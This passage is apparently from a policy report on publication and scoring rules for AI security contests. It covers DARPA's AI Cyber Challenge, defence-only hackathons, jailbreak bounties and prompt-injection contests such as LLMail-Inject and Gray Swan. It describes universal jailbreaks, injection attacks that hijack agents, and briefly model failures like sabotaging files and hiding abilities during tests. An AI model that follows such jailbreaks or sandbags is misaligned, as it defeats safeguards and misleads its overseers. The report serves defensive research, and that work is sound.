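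Money doesn't seem to limit attacks much. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that attacks end sooner is also unlikely to apply fully to AI agents. Attackers gave up on a published flaw once it stopped working, but an agent can move on to another. Defenders have some options against agents that they lack against exploit code. They can learn to recognise an agent's patterns of behaviour, and the company that runs the underlying AI model can cut off an abusive customer, unless that customer has downloaded the model.

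The findings on timing probably transfer better than those on volume. Publication gave attackers a head start in both older studies, and there is no obvious reason publishing a working agent would be different.

### What defenders gain

An organiser should count defenders' gains the same way as attackers' gains, including only the attacks that defenders would not have prevented with other tools. In the invented example, suppose that security teams use the published entry to prevent 20 attacks a month. If other tools would not have prevented a quarter of these, and an equivalent entry is three months away, publication prevents 20 × 0.25 × 3 = 15 attacks. This reduces the net increase from 30 attacks to 15. If good alternatives lower the share to 5% and the wait is one month, publication prevents 20 × 0.05 × 1 = 1 attack and adds two.

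Good alternatives to a tool therefore reduce the benefit of publishing it as well as the harm. An organiser who says that a tool gives attackers nothing new should not expect it to do much for defenders. But the two reductions can differ in size. A small charity with no security budget might gain more from a free tool than a criminal group that already has three similar ones.

Attack material can help defenders. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* describes how to turn exploit code into rules for detecting attacks. For 33 of the 45 flaws it examines, Python exploit code was public a median of 22 days before anyone published such a rule. Defenders could have used that time to prepare, but attackers could have used it too.

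Tools that are good at attacking are not always good at repairing. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave AI agents the same 209 known flaws to exploit and to fix. One agent exploited 201 and fixed 178, and another exploited 167 and fixed 120. A third exploited 161 and fixed 175, but the difference could be chance. In tests on flaws that were not public, repair scores were higher in two cases and attack scores in three.

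Some of the repairs were also incomplete. In tests by Heldt and colleagues, another attack got through in 92 of the 524 cases where a defending agent had stopped the original one. Organisers who want defenders to benefit should not assume that a winning attack agent can simply be repurposed for defence.

Defenders can also benefit without publication. The Glasswing firms found and fixed more flaws while attackers had no access to the model. When an organiser could give a tool to selected defenders privately, publishing it adds only the help it gives to everyone else. That help can still be considerable, and Mosk warns that restricted access creates a security gap between firms in different countries.

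### "It would exist anyway"

Researchers sometimes defend publishing a tool by arguing that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. That would make the release harmless only if an equivalent exists or is about to appear, attackers are as likely to use the equivalent as the released tool, and any difference in timing does no harm.

The claim that equivalent tools are already available is often true of hacking agents in late 2026, because several similar ones are in circulation. It is less convincing for a contest that offers a large prize for something nobody has built. People who make this argument can also make it true by publishing an equivalent themselves. When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 over concerns about misuse, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that holding it back was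 futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set aside the possibility that others will publish, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a sponsor or student league that sets the rules for many events. If every contest publishes because the others do, together they may supply most of the tools. A sponsor or league can still use the formula, but should estimate how long an equivalent tool would take to appear outside all its events. What others will publish still matters to the organiser of a single small contest, because it affects how much harm that organiser can prevent.

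Attackers do change tools. Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing program that criminals widely misused, appeared in more than a quarter of Google's investigations in 2021 but only 2% in 2025, according to Help Net Security. But this took four years, and two tools that can do the same things may not be equally easy to use. Ghandour points out that many small organisations used to rely on being too small to bother with. A tool that makes attacks easier can put them at risk even if it contains no new ideas.

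A prize might also draw attackers' attention to a tool they would otherwise have overlooked. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), exploit code on GitHub tends to be more popular when attackers are known to have used the flaw. But news of the attacks could be leading people to the code, and CyberStrikeAI, which placed 17th, shows that attackers may take up a tool that didn't rank near the top.

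The claim that timing is harmless is the weakest of the three. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a scenario in which researchers find a flaw that a company needs six months to fix, while attackers need three months to build an attack from a published description. If the researchers publish immediately, users face three months of attacks. If they tell the company and wait for the fix, users avoid those attacks, even though the same information is eventually published.

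No fix of this kind is coming for a hacking agent, so a delay of a few months protects people less. It still prevents the extra attacks that would have happened in those months, and it helps more if defenders use the time to close old accounts and tighten their logins. "It would exist anyway" is a good reason not to worry much about a minor variation on a tool that attackers already have, but the argument is weak when used to justify publishing the first tool that makes a difficult attack easy.

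## Choosing what contestants build and what wins

An organiser who thinks a contest's entries would add too much risk can change the task before anyone starts building. The main choice is whether to reward attack alone, attack paired with repair, or defence alone. The Tencent hackathons rewarded attack alone. The US government's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, paid teams to find flaws and repair them. The SANS Institute's 2026 hackathon rewarded teams only for investigating break-ins.

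The scoring matters as much as the theme, because contestants build whatever earns points. A contest that its organiser calls defensive can still produce attack tools if most of the points are for breaking things.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Each team had to build a program that finds and repairs flaws in other software without human help. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set the prizes at $29.5 million. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven, each of which received $2 million and had a year to improve its program.

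Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the final in *SoK*. The organisers copied 24 real open-source projects and planted 63 flaws in the copies. Of the 48 scored challenges, 16 required a system to search a whole project and 32 required it to check a recent change to the code. The systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

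DARPA had held a similar contest from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper from the later contest's winning team, the earlier systems found, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs. Those programs ran on an artificial type of computer, so the systems would have been of little direct use to outsiders. When DARPA switched to real software, the entries became more useful to both defenders and attackers.

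#### How DARPA scored a flaw

A system had to prove a flaw by submitting an input that reliably crashed the program, and it earned nothing for only describing a flaw it suspected. A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). The patch had to remove at least one flaw, and the program still had to pass its normal tests. A system could earn up to 1 point for judging whether another tool's warning was correct. It could also earn up to 7 points for a "bundle", which linked findings about the same flaw, but an incorrect bundle lost points.

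Proofs, patches and judgements lost value over time:

points = maximum × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time))

An immediate submission therefore earned full points and a last-minute one earned half.

A system that immediately proves a flaw and stops earns 2 points. One that also patches the flaw and correctly links the proof and patch in a bundle earns 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, six times as much. DARPA (2025) described patching as having three times the weight of finding, but that ratio excludes the 4 points for the bundle.

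DARPA then multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A system that was right half the time lost about 6% of its points, and one that was right a fifth of the time lost 41%. This kept teams from gaining by flooding the organisers with guesses, without heavily penalising an occasional mistake.

Two of DARPA's decisions limited the reward for attack. A crash was enough to prove a flaw, so teams gained nothing by turning the crash into control of a computer, which is what an attacker usually wants. In the final, a system could earn points for patching a flaw it had not proved. The semifinal had required the proof first, and Zhang and colleagues say that requirement disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but weak at finding flaws.

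Paying for repairs also required rules against fake ones. For example, teams were not allowed to fix an error in how a program releases memory by stopping it from releasing any. The organisers reserved the right to check patches by hand after the round.

DARPA published a draft of the scoring and took comments for a month. Trail of Bits, a security company that later came second, noted in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) that the high reward for patches was meant to stop teams from only hunting for flaws. It warned against reusing old flaws, which AI models might have memorised, and objected to naming the software projects in advance. For the final, the organisers wrote mostly new flaws and kept the projects secret. They did not adopt the company's suggestion to score how much a patch slowed a program down, although they considered recognising this outside the scoring.

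#### Results and costs

Together, the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, teams found 37% and patched 25%. The scores and spending below come from Zhang and colleagues. Bundles and judgements account for most of the remaining points.

| Team | Final score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Spending in the final | Prize for the final |
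|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | $103,300 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $39,600 | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $31,800 | $1.5 million |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | $75,400 | None |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | $57,800 | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | $39,800 | None |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | $7,800 | None |

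The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for proofs but came sixth overall, because it lost most of its patch points to a software fault. If the contest had scored only proofs, the same results would have put it second, which shows how much the scoring weights can change a ranking. However, the teams would have built different systems for such a contest.

The accuracy rule also affected the prizes. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, but fewer than a third of its patches counted as correct. It lost 16.3 points, finished 8.7 points behind and received $1.5 million less.

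The scores did not measure skill alone, however. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), published the day before the results, suggested that teams' understanding of the scoring was probably the most important factor. Zhang and colleagues later concluded that reliability explained most of the gap. DARPA had held three practice rounds, but Trail of Bits and Theori still stopped gaining many points partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

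DARPA's average cost of about $152 per "competition task" makes the systems sound cheaper than the teams' own figures do. Trail of Bits (2025) found 28 flaws and patched 19. Its spending works out at about $1,400 per flaw found, not counting two years of development. That may still be a good price for expert work, but an organiser should not budget on the basis of $152.

Repairs also take more work to judge than attacks. A computer can confirm that an input crashes a program, but a patch can pass every automated test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried two ready-made AI repair tools on the planted flaws and had experts examine the patches that passed. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Checking each tool's patches took a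 week of one person's time.

#### How the scoring shaped the systems

Zhang and colleagues examined the code of all seven systems, and much of it reflects the scoring. Every system submitted proofs as soon as it could, because an accurate duplicate did not reduce the team's accuracy. Duplicate patches did reduce accuracy, so four teams wrote software to find the smallest set of patches that covered all their proofs. Three teams tried to patch flaws they had not proved, but held most of these patches back. Theori waited at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

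The contest gave teams little reason to use AI models that anyone can download, because commercial models were a safer way to win. About 94% of the spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track for downloadable models, which would suit volunteer programmers with little money. An organiser worried about misuse might prefer commercial models, because their makers can cut off abusive customers. But this is a weak safeguard once the code is public, since users can often connect it to a different model.

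### Real flaws and how the organisers reported them

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27. The total probably rose because people were still checking the findings after the contest.

Woeste's employer, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, helped to handle the reports. It chose a specialist company, Ada Logics, to reproduce each flaw before anyone contacted the software's maintainers. This was meant to spare the maintainers, many of whom already receive large numbers of poor-quality reports. For confirmed flaws, the organisers and their partners used coordinated disclosure with a 90-day limit, and sent the maintainers the proof and advice on a fix.

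Not all 27 findings were security problems. The developers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, tell users to expect errors of any type when processing a file, so some crashes there didn't count as security flaws. An automated testing service had already found another flaw, but nobody had fixed it. Some projects had fixed their flaws before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this was probably because contest teams had given them test programs that found the same bugs.

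An organiser who uses real software therefore needs money and staff for this work after the event, even if every intended flaw is artificial. Scoring can't replace this work, because a crash that earns points may be behaviour the software's developers already accept.

### The condition that finalists publish their systems

Teams could accept the prizes and compete in the final only if they agreed to release their systems as open-source software, according to DARPA (2024). The condition covered both the code and any AI models a team had trained for its system. Teams had to let the organisers see their training data but did not have to publish it. Kathleen Fisher, a DARPA office director, says in the podcast episode *AIxCC* (DARPA, 2025) that teams had to make their systems open source "to get their money".

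The condition worked. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* lists systems from all seven finalists, including Lacrosse, which scored only 9.6 points, but Tencent's catalogue is missing most of the leading teams from its second contest.

DARPA wanted defenders to get the technology quickly. Much of the software behind hospitals, power networks and other essential services is open-source. Volunteers maintain a lot of it, and they probably can't afford a commercial flaw-finding service. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the released systems would help defenders find and patch flaws as attackers were using AI too.

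Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a program that finds flaws is also useful to attackers. Zhang and colleagues accept that people could adapt the systems to produce attacks automatically, but argue that the systems also repair flaws, which helps defenders act before attackers do. Their group includes members of three finalist teams and staff of the company that organised the contest, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

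Their answer is only partly convincing, because an attacker can use the part of a system that finds flaws and ignore the part that repairs them. In Buttercup, Trail of Bits' system, these are separate components. A repair also protects users only after the maintainers accept it and users install it, while an attacker can start work on a flaw immediately.

The systems leave attackers with more to do than Cairn does, because they produce a crash, whereas Cairn tries to carry out the whole break-in. DARPA probably reduced the harm from publication by not rewarding anything beyond a crash. That limit offers less protection now, because other AI agents can do some of the remaining work, as tests by Heldt and colleagues showed.

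#### Later use

After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Some teams have continued to find flaws. Woeste reports that Fuzzing Brain found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have patched 36 of those flaws. Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and nine have been fixed. 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in or around the Linux kernel and ten in other software. These figures may overlap with the 83, so adding them together could count some flaws twice.

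Companies that run essential services have been slower to adopt the systems. Theori, which now sells a version of its system, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five such companies. Some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, through a partnership with the US health department, but it built a new system for that work.

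These benefits are substantial, but they are weak evidence for compulsory publication. The teams that built the systems found nearly all of the reported flaws, and they would have had their own code without publication. The benefit of publication comes from what other people did with the code, and much less is known about that. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, now hosts two projects that came out of the contest, which may make outside use more common.

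Most of the original entries were also hard for outsiders to use. They ran on large groups of rented computers, and Trail of Bits' contest versions depended on DARPA systems that have since shut down. *Buttercup is now open-source!* explains that Trail of Bits therefore made a separate version for an ordinary laptop. This version probably helped small software projects more than the compulsory release did, but it also made the tool easier for less skilled attackers to run.

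Misuse of the finalists' systems would be difficult to detect. None of the five attack tools discussed earlier was a finalist's system, but this is only weak evidence that attackers don't use the finalists' systems. Cairn connects to its victims' computers, where investigators can find traces of it. But a flaw-finder can examine public code on the attacker's own computer, so the victim sees only the later attack, which could have exploited a flaw found some other way.

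DARPA could have reduced one risk by delaying the systems' release until the maintainers had issued fixes or the 90 days were up. Four of the systems were already public on the day it announced the winners, when reporting of the real flaws had barely begun. Anyone with enough money could have run a released system on the same projects to look for the same unfixed flaws. A delay would have done defenders little harm, because the teams could have kept using their own systems in the meantime.

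### Contests that separate attack from defence

Amazon's Nova AI Challenge had some university teams attack AI coding assistants and others defend them. This gives defenders opponents who can respond to what they do, unlike a fixed set of test attacks. But the attacking teams have no reason to build anything that repairs weaknesses, so half of the teams finish with a tool made only for attack. In DARPA's contest, a team that built only an attack tool would have given up most of the available points.

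Other contests reward attack alone, such as a Singapore contest for automated jailbreak methods and a New York University student contest on using AI to attack hardware. An automated method carries more risk than a single jailbreak because its user may be able to produce new jailbreaks after the model's maker has blocked the old ones. An organiser who only wants to know how well a model's safeguards work could instead pay for individual jailbreaks and report them privately to the maker.

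The SANS Institute's 2026 hackathon, Find Evil!, rewarded only defensive work. Contestants had two months to improve an AI agent that investigates computers after a break-in. The agent connects an AI model to more than 200 existing investigation tools. According to the SANS Institute (2026), prizes totalled just over $22,000, including $10,000 for the winner, and more than 1,100 people had registered by the launch. The institute hoped to end up with two or three packages that any security worker could install.

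Judges were to consider accuracy, how well the agent handled the AI model's false statements, what limits were placed on the agent, and whether it kept a good record of its actions. An attack contest could use some of these criteria. Points for built-in limits and complete records would encourage teams to build agents that are easier to control and investigate, although an attacker could remove these features from a published copy.

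A defence-only task can still produce a harmful result. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute said that his original agent had the same architecture as one that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used for attacks. Someone who learns to build an investigation agent could use much of that knowledge to build an attack agent. Still, someone who downloads an investigation agent has to change it considerably before it can break into anything, whereas Cairn was ready to use.

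### Whether defence needs attack

Supporters of attack contests can argue that nobody can study a defence without attacking it. DARPA's contest partly supports this argument. Its organisers tested each patch against their own proofs and those from all the teams, which could expose a patch that blocked one version of an attack but missed another. Zhang and colleagues found that the systems with more accurate patches tended to test them against several proofs, run further automated attacks on the patched program or have an AI model criticise the result. Repair was also harder when a crash revealed little about its cause.

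But this only shows that somebody needs an attack, not that the contestants have to build it or that anybody has to publish it. In the experiment with ready-made repair tools, Zhang and colleagues gave the tools a proof and a crash report for each planted flaw, so the tools didn't have to find any flaws themselves. One tool correctly patched 31 of the 63 flaws, and the other patched 33. An organiser could run an entire repair contest this way.

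Proofs that crash the software are fairly safe to use in a contest if the flaws are planted. Planted flaws exist only in the contest's copies of the software, so the proofs are almost useless elsewhere. The organiser can give contestants some of the proofs and keep others back to test whether a patch works beyond the examples they saw. Publishing the hidden proofs after the contest would let outsiders check the results.

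Teams in such a contest would learn to stop the attacks that the organiser had thought of, but real attackers might use others. Nobody would have found the real flaws that turned up during DARPA's final, because the organisers didn't know they were there. An organiser who wants to prepare teams for unforeseen attacks or find unknown flaws has to let contestants search for flaws, but can still decide separately what to do with the search tool.

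One option is to publish the repair software immediately and give the search software only to selected maintainers at first. The repair software would be useful on its own, because free testing services already produce crash reports for many open-source projects. DARPA's condition covered the whole system, so it did not allow this split.

Keeping attacks private is more important in contests on AI models, where organisers can't limit attacks to a planted flaw. A jailbreak that works on the contest's model may also work on products that people are using. Defenders need examples to train and test their safeguards, but the organiser can send these to model makers and trusted researchers instead of publishing them. The organisers of the agent-hijacking competition described earlier similarly gave their full data to two government institutes.

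Private sharing leaves out anyone the organiser doesn't know or trust. An organiser drawing up a list might start with big companies, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing. It could easily overlook the volunteers who maintain small projects, although DARPA designed its scoring largely for them. The organiser could partly make up for this by running the private flaw-finder on these volunteers' projects and sending them the confirmed flaws with suggested repairs.

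## Sponsor rules on secrecy, ownership and publication

In August 2025 OpenAI launched two events for people who could break its models' safeguards, with opposite rules on publication. Teams in a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, could earn marks for publishing their attack software. The other event, a bounty for biological jailbreaks, required all participants to keep their findings secret.

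The difference had a practical basis. Anyone could download the model in the Kaggle contest, so OpenAI could not fix copies already in circulation. The bounty covered GPT-5, which runs on computers OpenAI controls, so the company could fix a weakness before attackers heard about it.

In other contests the organiser collects every attack and chooses which ones to publish. Some have published the whole collection, and one published about 1% of its successful attacks.

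### Secret bounties for biological jailbreaks

OpenAI's biology bounties pay for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to ten biological and chemical questions from a fresh chat without triggering the company's moderation system. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000.

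In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but cut the list to five biology questions. Three months later OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

OpenAI invites people from a list of trusted testers and takes applications, which ask for a name, affiliation and experience. Those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications.

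There are good reasons to keep the prompts and answers secret. People with no skill at manipulating AI models could use a universal jailbreak until OpenAI fixed the weakness. A dangerous answer would stay dangerous even after the fix.

The same secrecy is harder to justify for findings and communications. A participant who thinks OpenAI has ignored a serious report apparently can't say so in public. The public terms also give no end date for the secrecy, unlike Pwn2Own's 90-day rule. An organiser could adapt OpenAI's agreement to keep prompts secret until the flaw is fixed and dangerous answers secret permanently, while letting participants discuss how the sponsor handled their reports.

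A sponsor can also publish results without publishing the attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the company's safeguards against misuse of chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge. In February 2025 Anthropic held a larger challenge with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Over eight days, 339 researchers had more than 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. These figures show outsiders that some participants got past the safeguards, but not how.

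Anthropic limited its next bounty to invited testers so that it could give them timely feedback, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Sponsors can therefore close a bounty for reasons other than secrecy.

### OpenAI's open contest on Kaggle

The Kaggle contest gave teams three weeks to find new ways to make the model gpt-oss-20b misbehave and offered ten prizes of $50,000. The details below come from one contestant's copy of the contest page, Sculley, Marks and Howard's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025).

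Each team could submit up to five findings and a write-up of its methods. The findings stayed private until the deadline, probably to stop teams from copying one another, since edit dates determined who had found a problem first. Judging began the next day and took about two weeks, so findings could become public before a judge had assessed them.

Teams could release tools even earlier. Judges could award up to ten marks for a team's code, and the top mark was for an easy-to-use package that other people had widely adopted during the contest. A team that wanted this mark had to release its tool before the judges saw it.

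Other marks also favoured tools that people outside the team could use. A finding scored highest for reproducibility if a program could demonstrate it automatically in many variations, and highest for method if the team had built a general-purpose testing tool. Both are reasonable to ask of researchers, but they also make an attack easier to repeat.

OpenAI had some reason to think this openness would add little risk. Many of the problems it asked for were the model's own failures, such as sabotaging files or hiding its abilities during tests, and a program that reveals them may be little use to a criminal. The company had also given a version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, extra training in biology and computer security so that it no longer refused dangerous requests, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high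 capability. Anyone who can retrain a model to remove its safeguards also has little need for a jailbreak.

However, some entries had a wider reach. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that one top-20 team studied general weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning. Closed models use similar safeguards.

MCML reports that more than 5,900 people joined and more than 600 entries came in. The contestant's copy of the page, evidently made earlier, shows 5,555 people but only 207 entries. Most entries therefore seem to have arrived late, which would be a problem for an organiser who wanted to check each one before it became public.

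OpenAI promised to publish a report and an open dataset of confirmed findings for testing other models. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, also published a write-up, and another contestant, Team Unit420 (2025), placed its code in the public domain, which it said the contest guidelines required.

Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomed the contest but noted that OpenAI, by releasing the model, had given up the power to enforce safeguards or revoke access. Weedon also asked how the company would choose which problems to fix, and whether the findings would lead to changes or only to documents. These questions matter to a sponsor that justifies publication by its benefits to defence. If nobody can fix the model, those benefits come mainly from improving later models and the software around them.

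### Contests in which the organiser collects the attacks

Contests on AI models often run on the organiser's website, which records every attempt, so the organiser has a collection of attacks even if contestants publish nothing. The collections below each contain the work of a few hundred to several thousand people.

| Contest | People | Attacks collected | Attacks published |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | More than 2,800 | More than 600,000 | All |
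| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | 839 | 208,095 | All |
| HackAPrompt 2.0, 2025 | More than 30,000 on the whole platform | About 16,900 records from one track | All from that track |
| Gray Swan agent contest, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded | 95 |

#### Full release

HackAPrompt was an early public contest in manipulating AI models. In Prompt Labs' *Challenge Rules* (2023), the organiser told contestants in advance that it planned to publish every prompt. It believed this would help people learn and lead to safer models.

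Prompt Labs promised to anonymise the data, but only by leaving out email addresses and other details that people supplied separately. The release would still include anything personal that contestants typed into a prompt. An organiser who plans a full release should repeat this warning on the page where people enter their attacks, because few contestants are likely to remember a clause in the terms. A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, put a warning in its chat window. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* quotes the notice, which said that the organisers might publish the conversations.

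In LLMail-Inject, contestants tried to hijack a simulated email assistant by sending it a message. Under Microsoft's (2024) rules, contestants own their entries but give the company an irrevocable licence to use them in almost any way, including in public datasets and to sell its products. Contestants therefore have no right to withdraw an attack they later regret. Microsoft also disclaims responsibility for what visitors to a public website do with the entries.

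The licence allowed Microsoft to publish the attacks but did not require it to. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the organisers used earlier entries to build a list of attacks to block for a follow-up contest in March 2025. They could have done this without publishing the entries. Publishing the data let other companies and researchers do similar work, but also gave attackers a large set of examples written to beat known defences.

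Releasing all of a contest's data is easier to defend when the model is already open. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, about 2,200 people tested eight AI models. The 2024 event used OLMo, a model that anyone can download. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* contains all the raw data from that event, including every request contestants sent to the model.

#### Partial release

HackAPrompt became more selective about publication as its tasks became more dangerous. Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 2.0* (2025) describes a contest with separate tracks and $100,000 in prizes. HackAPrompt has published all the submissions from one track, the Pliny track.

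Another track covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Learn Prompting's *4 New CBRNE Challenges + a $65,000 Prize Pool* promoted it as a partnership with OpenAI. Three of the new challenges were to write a jailbreak template that would work for a variety of harmful requests. About two months after this track closed, OpenAI started taking applications for its GPT-5 bounty, which had a very similar goal but required secrecy.

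The attacks from the weapons track don't appear to be public. HackAPrompt's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists only the 2023 collection and the Pliny track. HackAPrompt gives no reason there, but an obvious one is the danger of publishing working jailbreaks for weapons questions. Contestants could still post their own prompts unless the rules forbade it.

The Gray Swan contest's organisers were the most selective about what they published. They released only attacks that worked on Qwen, a downloadable model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and failed on every closed model in the contest. They gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on downloadable ones. Other researchers can ask to have a model tested against a private set of 2,679 attacks, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* This lets them learn how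 well the model resists without seeing the attacks.

The organisers had good reason to be careful, because they found general attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. However, their filter protected some people better than others. They checked whether an attack also worked on closed models, several of whose makers were partners in the contest, but accepted that it worked on Qwen. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, isn't among the partners named in the paper, and Qwen users had no say in that decision.

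The filter also could not show whether an attack would work on models outside the contest or on later ones. Gray Swan could check this over time, because it has repeated the contest with newer models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it held five more rounds between early 2026 and August. An organiser of a recurring contest could release old attacks once they no longer work on the models people use.

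0DIN, a bounty programme for AI models, decides how much to publish about each finding individually. *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes its dataset, which gives basic facts about each weakness, such as its type and the affected model. For a vetted subset, the dataset also includes the prompts that trigger the weakness and ways of detecting them. This takes more work than publishing everything or nothing, but it gives defenders something to use even when a prompt is too dangerous to include.

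### How the rules compare

In the table, "not stated" means that the public rules or contest page does not address the point. The agreement that OpenAI's bounty participants sign may cover more. The official Kaggle rules may also cover more, since the Kaggle column relies mainly on the contestant's copy of the page.

| | OpenAI biology bounty | OpenAI Kaggle contest | LLMail-Inject | HackAPrompt 2023 |
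|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns an entry | Not stated | Public domain, according to one team | The contestant | Not stated |
| Publication by contestants | Forbidden | Write-up required; marks for public code | No clause against it | No clause against it |
| Delay | Secrecy has no stated end date | Findings private until the deadline | None stated | Organiser publishes after the contest |
| Main prohibitions | Revealing prompts, answers, findings or communications | Retraining the model | Automated entry, multiple accounts, cheating | Hacking the contest software, breaking a platform's terms |
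| Penalty | Not stated | Not stated | Disqualification, damages, a ban from Microsoft promotions | Removal of offensive entries |
| Safe harbour | Not stated | Not stated | None | None |

Only OpenAI's biology bounty clearly stops contestants from releasing a dangerous attack. Microsoft's penalties are much more explicit, but they protect the fairness of the contest and the company's systems. A contestant who published a harmful tool after LLMail-Inject ended would apparently have broken no rule, though publishing a solution during the contest might have counted as collusion between teams, which the rules forbade.

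Some rules protect the sponsor's reputation instead. GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, immediately disqualifies anyone in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* who tries to discover who owns a model. Gray Swan also hid the models' names, but did so to stop contestants from choosing targets by reputation, which would have distorted the results. Hiding names during a contest can therefore be good practice, but an organiser should decide in advance whether to reveal them afterwards, because users of a weak model have an interest in knowing that it is weak.

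Unclear rules can also harm honest contestants. Microsoft allowed teams to send entries to LLMail-Inject through a programming interface, but banned using "any automated system to participate". It probably meant to stop teams from flooding the contest, since it also limited each team to one entry a minute. But a team that wrote a program to generate and send attacks could not be sure it was following the rules. HackAPrompt similarly asked people in its terms to make AI models produce text that the models' makers didn't intend, but also forbade materials that violated those makers' terms of service.

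A sponsor has the most influence before it pays the prizes. DARPA used that influence to make the AI Cyber Challenge finalists release their systems, and a sponsor could use it equally well to delay a release, for example by holding back part of the prize until an agreed date. Threatening to sue is likely to be less effective against students, who may be unable to pay damages and may live in another country.

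### Ordinary hackathon terms

An organiser without a lawyer may start from ready-made terms. Under OpenAI's *Hackathon terms* (2022), entrants keep ownership of their work, but OpenAI gets a permanent, irrevocable right to display it. The template in Google's *Participating in Hackathons* gives the organiser and its partner companies a broader right to publish, adapt and distribute entries.

These terms suit most hackathons, because most entries, such as an app that tracks washing machines, do no harm if several people publish them. An attack tool entered under these terms stays private only if both sides keep it private, because the contestant can publish it as the owner and the organiser can publish it under the licence. If the developer of ARTEX had entered it under terms like these, the organiser could have kept its own copy online after the developer withdrew the tool.

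A short extra clause could solve this. Both sides could agree not to publish an entry until someone has reviewed it, and the organiser could give up its licence to publish if the review finds a serious risk. The clause should also cover slides, videos and logs, which may contain enough detail for someone to rebuild a tool.

Many organisers also use a general competition host with its own terms. Toyota GR's 2025 hackathon on the hosting site Devpost, for example, required entrants to open a Devpost account and follow the licences of the software tools they were given. An organiser running an attack contest on Devpost or Kaggle, or with Major League Hacking, should ask before launch whether the host accepts dual-use entries and who can remove one quickly. A general ban on illegal content would not show whether such entries are accepted, since attack tools are often legal to own and share.

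### Control over access to models

A sponsor that supplies an AI model can influence what contestants do without owning their work. Its usage policy prohibits certain uses of the model, and the sponsor can close the account of anyone who breaks the policy. A stricter option is vetted access, where people must show who they are and why they need the model before the sponsor lets them use it or relaxes some of its safeguards for them.

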